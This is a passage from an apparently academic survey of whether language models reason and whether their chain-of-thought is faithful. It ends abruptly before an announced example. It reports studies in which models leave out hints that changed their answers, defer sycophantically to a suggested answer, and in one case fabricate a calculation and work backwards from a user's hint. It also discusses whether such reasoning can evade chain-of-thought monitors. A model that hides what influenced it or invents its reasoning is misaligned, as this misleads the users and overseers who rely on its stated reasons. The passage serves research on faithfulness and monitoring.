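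Stoljar and Zhang defend the second premise by arguing that a model learns from words, so any premise beliefs it has are about which tokens tend to follow which, and such beliefs don't support conclusions about the world. The last step seems hasty. Someone who knew only that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is" would have fairly good evidence that Paris is the capital of France, given the warrant that people mostly write the truth about capitals. Stoljar and Zhang also allow that a model's conclusions might be about tokens, in which case its inferences could be correct. But then the model would be rational by their own definition, though only about tokens, and the second premise would be false.

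To support the first premise, they ask us to imagine a thinker who "in no case at all responds correctly to its evidence". They say it would be better to conclude that this isn't a thinker. They mean the premise as a generalisation about thinkers, so it allows for familiar human biases.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that an irrational system still thinks, because the incorrect inferences it makes are still inferences, and making inferences is thinking. A maths teacher who marks a step wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil inferred nothing. This is consistent with the theories above. Someone who wrongly takes premises to support a conclusion has still taken them to support it. A mind could have a fallacy as one of its built-in rules. And a lioness who attacks a giraffe after a storm has left the sand slightly too thin to trap it has still made an inference, though a bad one.

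All of this is true, but it doesn't refute the first premise. Stoljar and Zhang can agree that an irrational model would be a thinker, and reply that models make no inferences at all and so are not irrational. The premise is weak for a different reason, which is that their defence of it is about a thinker who is *never* right, while their definition of rationality requires being right in *most* cases. A student who gets 30% of inferences right is irrational by that definition but is obviously thinking, and the defence doesn't rule out a model like that.

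### Association, inference and counter-evidence

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if models think at all, they probably only associate, the way "Paris" brings "France" to mind, rather than reason. They support this with a behavioural test based on how people lose associations and give up inferences.

Someone who gets sick after eating lutefisk, a fish dish, will feel queasy at the smell of it. Learning that somebody had poisoned the fish won't cure the queasiness. Extinction, in which the person smells the dish repeatedly without getting sick, can weaken it, and so can counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite feeling to the smell. Inferences, by contrast, respond to evidence. In an example from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, you learn that bananas are really red and that you have been the victim of an elaborate prank, and you immediately stop inferring that something is yellow because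 it is a banana.

So the test is to find out what can directly change a transition. If extinction and counterconditioning can and reasons can't, then the transition is probably associative. Gottlieb and colleagues consider four ways to change what a model does:

- **Further training on text.** Suppose a model knows only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After training on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", it stops predicting that word. They count this as extinction.
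- **Training on human ratings.** If raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops writing it. They count this as counterconditioning.
- **Changing the temperature**, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. This acts on everything at once, like an electrode in the brain, so they don't count it as a direct change.
- **Talking to the model.** This is the hard case.

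Suppose a model calls Baltimore the capital of Texas, then corrects itself when the user points out that Baltimore isn't in Texas. Gottlieb and colleagues say the model hasn't responded to a reason, even though it looks as if it has. On their account, a thinker acts for a reason only if the thinker believes it. If a model has beliefs, its parameters store them, and the parameters don't change during a conversation. The model therefore can't come to believe what the user tells it, so the user's remark can't be its reason for changing the answer.

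They also consider whether the remark might rationally redirect the model's attention. But on the account of attention they use, we can assess attention as rational only when an inference controls it, so we would have to know whether the model makes inferences before we could apply the account.

The argument about parameters applies to *standing* beliefs, the kind a person keeps while asleep. But Gottlieb and colleagues also count momentary judgments as thoughts, and a person can reason from something they have just heard and will forget in a minute. They would need to show that nothing in a model's temporary activity could serve as such a judgment. Their own example makes that look difficult. A model that reads 1 → 3, 2 → 5, 3 → 7, 4 → ? can answer 9 without any change to its parameters, and they grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning.

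Within a conversation, the model meets the standard of the banana example, because one sentence of evidence changes its answer without repeated pairing. In a new conversation it may answer "Baltimore" again, as a person with amnesia might.

A single correction is weak evidence, however, because models also change right answers when users push back without a good reason. A better test would compare the model's responses to a relevant objection ("Baltimore is in Maryland") and an irrelevant one in the same tone ("Baltimore has nine letters"). A model that revised its answer only after the relevant objection would be responding to the content of the objection. That would count against pure association, though it wouldn't show that the model takes the evidence to support any conclusion.

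The test also depends heavily on how models learn. Engineers could train a network by repeated scoring until it applied a rule of logic without error. The test would still class the network's transitions as associative if only further training could change what it did.

### Models as Markov processes

Højer argues from mathematics that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what models do. A Markov process is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. A language model fits this description if the state is the text it can currently read. Let *V* be its vocabulary and *L* the largest number of tokens it can take in. With its parameters θ fixed, the model is a function

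$$\kappa_\theta : V^{\le L} \to \Delta(V)$$

that gives each possible text a probability distribution over the next token. This function is a Markov kernel. Training adjusts it to match the patterns in a collection of text, and nothing in that goal requires it to respect logic. Højer concludes that when a model's output looks logical, it reflects regularities in the data.

Højer offers two definitions for measuring how far a kernel respects logic anyway. The first, transformation invariance, is the rewriting test from earlier in formal terms. Let *T* be a set of logic-preserving rewritings, such as changes to the order of the premises. The kernel is approximately invariant if, for every rewriting *t* in *T*,

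$$TV\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon_T$$

Here *TV* is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. For inferential invariance, take a rule of logic *r*. Whenever *y* follows from *x* by that rule, the kernel should satisfy

$$\kappa_\theta(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta_r$$

and this should also hold after the rewritings. A perfectly logical kernel would have both ε and δ equal to zero.

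Suppose the prompt is "If it rained, the streets are wet. It rained. Are the streets wet?" and the rewriting swaps the first two sentences. With invented probabilities:

| Next token | Original order | Swapped order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| No | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Anything else (treated as one token) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The differences add up to 0.20, so the distance is 0.10, which is the smallest ε that fits. The valid answer gets a probability of at least 0.80 in both orders, so the smallest δ is 0.20.

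These measurements are useful, but the definition of the second requires valid conclusions to be probable without requiring invalid ones to be improbable. A kernel that answered "Yes" to every question would get a perfect score of zero on both, even though it would also fallaciously answer "Yes" if told that the streets are wet and asked whether it must have rained. The definition also needs adapting for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Such a model might give "Yes" almost no chance of being the next token and still always answer "Yes" after its chain of thought.

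The Markov description of a language model rules out unlimited memory and any influence from text outside the context window, but it doesn't rule out following logical rules. A program that checks proofs follows logical rules, and a computer with finite memory running that program is also a Markov process. Its state is everything in its memory and processor, and each state determines the next, so every probability is 0 or 1.

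The dispute over whether a language model makes inferences is about what kind of calculation produces its probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>5000</sup> possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. No collection of text could cover more than a tiny fraction of them, so the model has to calculate its answers to new prompts somehow.

### What training to predict text can teach

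The part of Højer's argument about training is stronger, and *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) illustrates it well. The paper discusses base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Earlier researchers had found a mechanism that one such model uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". The mechanism finds the names, suppresses the one that appears twice, and outputs the other, "Mary".

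A mechanism that only suppresses repeated terms can look like logical inference. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", it will output C, which is correct. Given "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", it will also output C, which does not follow from the premises. In both cases A and B each appear twice and C appears once. A test containing only valid arguments would not distinguish this mechanism from logical inference.

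Chan and colleagues add that a base model's objective may not be to answer correctly. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be predicting the text well. This objection doesn't apply to models that developers have trained further to answer correctly. Those models still predict tokens, but their training also rewards correct answers.

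Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, go further and argue that "it's just predicting the next token" is a weak objection. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task, and as with sums, a model might learn to do it properly or by some trick. They point out that people explain human behaviour both by brain activity and by beliefs without treating the two as rivals. Anyone who thinks the lower-level explanation rules out the higher-level one for models needs to say why it doesn't for humans. They also object that the next-token explanation fits any output, so it can't be used to predict what a model will get right.

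Grzankowski and colleagues also answer arguments from models' mistakes. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so this is more like bad eyesight than bad reasoning. Models have also failed on a version of an old riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models kept giving it even when the riddle said that the mother had just died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with people who say that Moses took two of each animal onto the Ark, forgetting that it was Noah. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from one blunder that models never reason. But in making it, they concede that the blunder comes from association, and the comparison can't show that models' right answers come from anything better.

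*Deflating Deflationism* defends a modest positive view. Grzankowski and colleagues think it can be legitimate to credit models with beliefs and desires on theories that require little more than internal states with the right content and effects. They list rational deliberation among the things that may require much more. A defender of the taking condition could therefore accept most of what they say.

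Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, makes the stronger claim that language models draw reasonable inferences across a wide range of subjects. In one example, Rothschild asked a version of GPT-4 what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off the edge, depending on the slope and the friction. The answer is sensible, although it didn't consider that a roll standing on its end might stay put. Rothschild argues that models can't be finding answers like this ready-made, because there isn't enough text in the world.

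Rothschild also suggests why predicting text should lead to inference. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. Language leaves out almost everything except what people care about, which makes it far easier to work out what comes next.

Much of this apparent contradiction of Gottlieb and colleagues is about the word "inference". Rothschild explicitly uses it in a mechanical sense, in which the system takes in some information and puts out reasonable conclusions. In the toilet-roll example, Rothschild judges how plausible the model's conclusion is, which gives no evidence about how the model reached it.

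### Inside one model

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the model from more interpretable components called features, and labelled each feature by the text that activates it. For a particular prompt, they diagrammed which features affected which others, then checked the diagram by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

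In the study behind the Dallas example, features for Texas and for capitals together led the model to answer "Austin". Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", and swapping in the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople". The researchers also found a shortcut that went directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both a two-step route and a one-step association.

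The study also compared the model's written working with its internal activity. On a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the features matched the steps the model wrote, so the researchers judged the working faithful. In the cosine problem, which comes from the same study, the model worked backwards from a hint. It had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user had suggested that the answer was 4, so it needed a cosine of about 0.8 and wrote its steps to fit. Without a hint, it claimed to have calculated the cosine, but the researchers found no sign that it had. They judged faithfulness in only a few examples, by interpreting features they had labelled themselves.

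The simplest sceptical explanations have trouble accounting for the Dallas result. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, for instance, says that a model names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon because that is the most common way to continue the sentence. A similar explanation of "Austin" would leave out the Texas step, and changing that step changed the answer. Højer could still correctly call the whole process a regularity in the kernel, but that would no longer be a reason to deny that the model works through an intermediate step.

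Gottlieb and colleagues could accept the result and describe it as two associations in a row, one from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. They could also compare changing a model's internal activity to putting an electrode in a brain, a method that, in their view, can't distinguish association from inference.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory requires a rule that works by form alone, and the swaps don't show that the model has one. A separate stored link between each place and its capital would produce the same results. Invented places would make a better test. For example, researchers could tell a model that Zorb is in Quell and that the capital of Quell is Mip, then ask for the capital of the place where Zorb is. The model would have no stored link to supply the answer. Researchers would still have to look inside the model, because it could produce "Mip"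 by copying once it had identified Quell. Chan and colleagues describe a known mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copies whatever came next.

A defender of the taking condition would probably find the cosine problem the most telling. When the model worked backwards from the user's suggestion, it chose the premises because of the conclusion, which is the reverse of what Boghossian requires. On the square-root problem, the model worked in the right order, but nothing in the features shows that it *took* its steps to support the answer. Rothschild doesn't require this attitude and could count both the square-root and Dallas answers as inferences. But the same model can work towards an answer on one problem and backwards from it on the next, so even on Rothschild's view, a finding about one answer doesn't establish how the model produced another.

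## Chain-of-thought: hints that change the answer but go unmentioned

Researchers had to trace activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out that it had worked backwards from a user's suggestion. A simpler experiment needs only the model's text. Researchers add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the chain of thought mentions that the hint affected it. This tests whether the written reasons leave out something that influenced the answer, which is one part of faithfulness.

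### The experiment, and a correction for chance

The usual version goes like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the question only if the answer moves to C.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, read the chain of thought from the second run and decide whether it acknowledges the hint.

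Researchers keep only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, because in the others there is no influence to acknowledge. They then measure the share of the kept cases in which the chain of thought mentions the hint as an influence.

Some answers would have moved to C anyway, because models pick tokens with some randomness and a small change in wording can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models changed their answers about 1% to 5% of the time for these reasons, while the hints they studied changed 10% to 30% of reasoning models' answers.

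Researchers can correct for answers that change by chance. In an invented example with 1,000 four-option questions, 240 answers switch to the hinted option when the hint is added, and 40 switch to the two options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one, an average of 20 each. If chance favours no option, about 20 of the 240 switches to the hinted option were also chance, and the hint caused the other 220. If the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 88 cases, the raw acknowledgement rate is 88/240, or 37%, and the corrected rate is 88/220, or 40%.

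The correction matters more when a hint is weak. If only 30 answers had moved to the hinted option, the hint would have caused about 10 of those moves. Five acknowledgements would give an acknowledgement rate of 17% before the correction and 50% after it.

To correct for guessing, Anthropic has assumed that a model is equally likely to guess any answer, according to METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objects that a model may have ruled out some options and be guessing between the remaining two or three. METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 graduate-level science questions twice, without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, then got 16 of those right the second time. In an experiment where the hint gives the right answer, those 16 would look like unacknowledged uses of the hint. Some researchers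 now make guessing harder instead of correcting for it. *CRoS* (2026), for example, uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

### From the first study to twelve models

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed models' answers on a range of hard tasks, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. Even the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that this kind of experiment counts against the simplest picture, where the question produces the chain of thought, which then produces the answer.

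In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Young then tested twelve open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that each pointed to a wrong option. The five hints that added text to the question moved 10,276 answers to the hinted option, and Young scored each of these cases in two ways. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The other used a program to search for phrases such as "professor suggested", and a panel of three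 models to judge any case where the program found none.

| Hint | What it tells the model | Answers moved | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (phrases and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | An answer key in the question's tags gives this option | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
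| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | This came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young did not correct for chance. A correction would matter most for the consistency hint, which moved the fewest answers, but chance can't explain much of the gap. Each hint was used in 5,976 runs. If 5% of answers had moved by chance, and a third of those had landed on the hinted option, chance would account for about 100 of the 650 moves. Claude Sonnet 4's figure would then rise from 35.5% to 42%, still the lowest of the five.

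Young suggests that models mention a stolen answer key because training teaches them to flag wrongdoing, whereas admitting that they deferred to a professor may conflict with their training to think independently. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Why the rates vary so much

Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that changed their answers. The number of parameters a model uses explained only about 7% of the variation. Young attributes the differences to training methods, but the twelve models differ in many ways at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one of them. A model's overall rate also depends on which hints change its answer. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the grader hints that changed its answer but only 24.2% of the professor hints, so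 its overall rate would have been much higher if professor hints had changed its answer less often.

The scoring method can matter as much as the model. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young gives an example in which a model notes that the professor suggested B, then writes, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the model credits its answer to its own analysis. Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems closer to faithfulness, since the model gave a different answer when the prompt had no hint. A reader of this chain of thought would learn that the hint existed but be misled about its effect.

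The companion paper to *Lie to Me* shows that the ranking of models changes between the two scoring methods, although Young calls it stable in *Lie to Me*. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first when scored by phrases and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh when scored by Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scores 94.8% by the first method and 74.8% by the second, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study, though Young's hints were also more explicit and the model may have changed in between. No human labels exist for the 10,276 cases, so nobody knows which score is most accurate.

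Whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint also depends on where the hint appears and how directly it is stated. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's views, such as being liberal or conservative, and then asked about a related issue. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views. For all 15 models, it found such decisions less often when the evidence came through the tool, and less often when the model had to infer the user's views from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated them. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, found more such decisions in every model, but both differences remained.

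The problem also occurs without these artificial hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found that models answering ordinary questions had systematic biases they did not mention. Reasoning models did better than others but still had the problem.

### Testing what the model says about its reasons

Instead of searching for a mention of the hint, researchers can ask whether the chain of thought helps anyone predict what the model will do. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, have a second model, the simulator, read a question containing a hint, along with the first model's chain of thought and answer. The simulator then predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. Its score for each question is

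$$F = \mathbf{1}\left[g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c\right]$$

where $x_o$, $r_o$ and $y_o$ are the original question, chain of thought and answer, $x_c$ is the question without the hint, $g$ is the simulator's prediction and $y_c$ is the answer that the first model in fact gives. The score is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Comparing it with the score of a simulator that sees only the answer reveals how much the chain of thought adds. A model that blames the hint for every answer gets no advantage, because the simulator will then predict changes that don't happen.

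Hase and Potts also use the test for training. Where a chain of thought misleads the simulator, they have the model rewrite it to say plainly that the hint influenced the answer, then train the model on the rewrite. For one set of logic questions, this raised the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement is mostly limited to hints *for* an option. One model's combined score for detection and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% with those hints, but only from 53% to 57% with hints *against* an option. When the second question was a more general variation of the first, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the gains were a few points at most.

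In their main example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had said he was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. The model answers yes without that remark and no with it. Before training, its chain of thought mentions her opinion and then argues that eating the donut was a minor matter. (Hase and Potts say it doesn't mention her opinion, but the chain of thought they print does.) After training, the model argues that eating the donut was wrong, writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answers no.

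The trained version is more faithful, but its moral argument now supports the opposite answer. The untrained version gives a reason that lends some support to "no" but omits what made the difference. So a method can improve faithfulness while weakening the support for the answer.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose a related test of the reason a model gives. A researcher changes the factor that the chain of thought presents as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the chain of thought implies. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and says that the applicant's income was too low. The researcher raises the income and leaves everything else alone. If the model still rejects the application, low income wasn't decisive. If it now approves, the income did matter, but so might the applicant's postcode, which the model never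 mentioned. This test can show that a stated reason made no difference, whereas a hint experiment can reveal an unmentioned influence like the postcode. Neither method edits the written steps, so neither directly measures whether the answer depends on them.

### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

None of these experiments measures whether the written reasons support the answer. A chain of thought might give a plausible chemical argument for B, with each step following from the last, even though the model would have chosen D if the prompt hadn't mentioned the professor.

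Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. They argue that a short text can't list everything that affected a large computation, so a missing hint may mean the explanation is incomplete rather than false. They offer two main pieces of evidence, mostly from small models.

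First, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this reached nearly 90% with 16 samples. For the small models, it barely rose with more samples when the hint was in metadata or in a pattern of black squares. They say the steady rise for the professor hint fits incompleteness rather than faithfulness that occurs at random, but random mentions would also produce a steady rise. If each chain of thought had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup>, or 89%. A normal user, who sees only one chain of thought, would then learn about the hint 13% of the time. Their judge was also unreliable, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real in their own check.

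The second, better piece of evidence comes from chains of thought that the model wrote under the influence of a hint but that did not mention it. Attaching them to the original question, without the hint, made the hinted answer more probable. So some of the hint's influence on the answer passes through the written steps, and the model doesn't merely add them after settling on an answer. The steps are still an incomplete report, because a reader couldn't tell from them that the hint had shaped them.

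Evidence also suggests that the hint influences the model before the first reasoning step appears. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity from before that step. In predicting whether a model would use the hint, these classifiers did as well as another model that read the entire chain of thought.

Zaman and Srivastava are right to distinguish omission from fabrication. An explanation that doesn't mention the professor leaves out a cause, while one that describes a cosine calculation the model never did is false. But when the omitted factor changed the answer, the omission matters to anyone relying on the explanation.

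### Hints that take some working out

A model can use a hint like "The answer is C" without writing anything down, because it requires no working. METR tested whether models would still leave out a hint that was too complicated to use silently. It gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues that required some calculation. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. To find out which clues needed written work, METR also gave each model the clues without the problems and had it answer immediately.

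In 21,272 runs with clues that needed written work, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working on the clue nor said that it was using one. Under this relaxed standard, doing either counts as faithful. For example, if the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. METR counts that as faithful because the model shows the calculation, even though it made up the dream. When METR checked only whether the model acknowledged the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

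The count of three may also be too low. OpenAI's o3 judged the runs first, and people reviewed only those it marked unfaithful, so they would have missed any unfaithful runs it passed. The prompt also strongly encouraged the models to use the clues, which METR says may have made them mention the clues more.

Dhoot and Hao (2026) ran a similar comparison on 11 models in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, following a 2025 study of Google's Gemini models by Emmons and colleagues. One of their harder hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. With simple hints, every model chose the hinted option without acknowledging the hint more often than it chose that option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest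 for GPT-5.5. With the harder hints, it was at most 5 points.

Both studies support the view that tests with simple hints are a poor guide to how models behave on tasks they can't do without writing out their reasoning. But Dhoot and Hao point out that models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't work them out or didn't try to, in which case the hints had no influence to conceal.

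Whether a task requires written steps also depends on the model. Most of the 11 models needed them for hints that involved multiplying large numbers and taking the remainder after division by 4, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. This calculation is easier than it sounds because only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder. Models usually wrote out their working even when they could work out a hint silently, and no model concealed more than 30% of its uses of any type of hint in that experiment. Dhoot and Hao see this as good news, but warn that models could stop writing out their working if developers trained them in ways that rewarded evading monitors.

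## Chain-of-thought: edited, meaningless and missing steps

Researchers directly test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing them, replacing them with something meaningless, or stopping the model from writing any.

Models get more answers right when they write steps, which is a good reason to expect the answers to depend on the steps to some extent. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM eight worked examples before each question. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, a record at the time. They scored the answers with a key, so the gain is evidence about the correctness of the answers. They also read 50 chains of thought in which another model, LaMDA, had reached the right answer, and found the working correct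 in 48. The steps usually supported the right answers, but that doesn't show that the steps produced them.

### Why writing can help

Language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, has 36 layers. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, for the current token and earlier ones, but not those above, so a calculation with too many sequential steps won't fit into one pass. When the model writes a token, it takes that token as input to the first layer, and the calculation can continue. By writing a hundred tokens, Qwen3-4B can apply up to 3,600 layers in sequence.

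Suppose someone rearranges five cups 1,000 times and asks which one now hides the ball. Anyone who writes down the ball's position after each rearrangement can answer easily. But complexity theorists believe that a language model with a fixed number of layers can't follow the ball through arbitrarily many rearrangements without writing down intermediate steps.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input (its square or cube, say), transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues that written steps let a transformer with few layers solve serial problems that would otherwise require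 many layers.

These results show what a transformer could do with the right parameters, not that training will find them. The results also hold if the steps mean nothing to a reader. A model could record the ball's position as a digit, a colour or a nonsense word, as long as it could use the record later. The theory suggests that a model needs to write something when a problem is too long for one pass, but not otherwise.

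### Corrupting one step

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the main tests of whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. They cut the chain short and asked for the answer, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, or replaced the whole chain with dots. How much the answer depended on the chain varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended on it less.

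Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger version of the inserted-mistake test. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operation, such as a 2 to a 7. They inserted misleading arguments, such as a confident statement of the wrong answer, on the other two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (tasks chosen because earlier models did badly on them).

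The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed more errors on the benchmarks they found harder. The DeepSeek reasoning model followed few errors even where its accuracy was low. Jia and Mu suggest that it learned to check its work in training. However, they kept only its longer chains, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those of the other models.

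GSM8K differed from the other benchmarks in the kind of error as well as in difficulty. To separate the two, Jia and Mu tried both kinds of error on GSM8K and on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. For Gemma, the results were:

| Kind of error | GSM8K (easy) | Multistep arithmetic (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading argument | 6.5% | 18.6% |

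Both kinds of error did more damage on the hard problems. In a statistical model that Jia and Mu fitted to all 28,584 of Gemma's continuations, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. But on hard arithmetic, the kind of error makes a difference of 46 percentage points. With misleading arguments, moving from easy to hard problems makes a difference of only 12 points. The overall percentages obscure this because hard arithmetic is a small part of the pooled data.

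Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence for the effect of difficulty, because the format and the kinds of error stay the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

Claude Haiku sorted the continuations that simple rules couldn't classify. Two people checked 500 of the labels and agreed with 96% of them on whether the model had followed the error. They agreed much less often on whether a model that recovered had ignored or corrected the error. Changing the judge's prompt moved the share of recoveries labelled "ignored" from 4% to 89%, so only the rate of followed errors is reliable. Even that rate is probably too high for BIG-Bench Hard, where people found followed errors in 24% of a random sample, compared with 44% under the original labels. The order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

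In Jia and Mu's experiment, the model could still see the question and still had room to write, so it could have replaced the bad step with a good one and relied on that. The result is therefore narrower than their conclusion that on easy tasks a model "ignores its own reasoning", since a model that corrects a step and relies on the correction is still using its reasoning.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took away that opportunity. They corrupted a step, deleted the later ones and measured the model's preference for the right answer straight away. Let *m* be the margin by which the model's raw score for the right answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one. Their measure is

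$$\text{drop} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

A drop of 100 means that the model no longer prefers the right answer at all. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a drop of more than 96. Jia and Mu found that the same model followed only 12.4% of errors on the same benchmark when it could keep writing. So Llama does seem to need written steps for these problems, even though it can recover when one of them is wrong. (The measure can't separate the effect of the wrong step from the effect of losing the later ones.)

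Ye and colleagues also found a case where the model didn't need an intact chain. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about invented categories, Gemma-2-9B got 99% right, and its drop was −52.5, meaning that corrupting the chain made it *more* confident in the right answer. A reader could easily think the answers came from those chains.

### Changing a step without changing the text

An edited step leaves a visible contradiction in the text, and the model might be reacting to that. Activation patching avoids this problem by changing the model's internal activity instead of the text. Researchers record the activity while the model processes one prompt, then insert it at the matching point while the model processes another. The experiment that swapped Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same general idea.

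Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied patching to steps that models had written themselves. Their problems use made-up names, so a model can't know the answers in advance. Here is an example of the same type:

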